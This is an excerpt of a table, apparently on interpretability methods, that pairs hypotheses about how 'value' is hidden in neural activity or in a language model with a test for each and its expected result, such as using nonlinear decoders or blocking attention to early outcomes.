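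| Synapses hold value silently | Deliver the same brief input during each pause | The response depends on value |
| The code is curved | Test a nonlinear decoder on new blocks | It finds value that the linear one missed |
| Value lies in a weak direction | Look for value before discarding any dimensions | Value reappears outside the main components |
| Opposite responses cancel | Give each neuron its own weight | Value appears although the average is flat |
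| A language model recalculates value | Block attention to early outcomes | The influence of those outcomes disappears |
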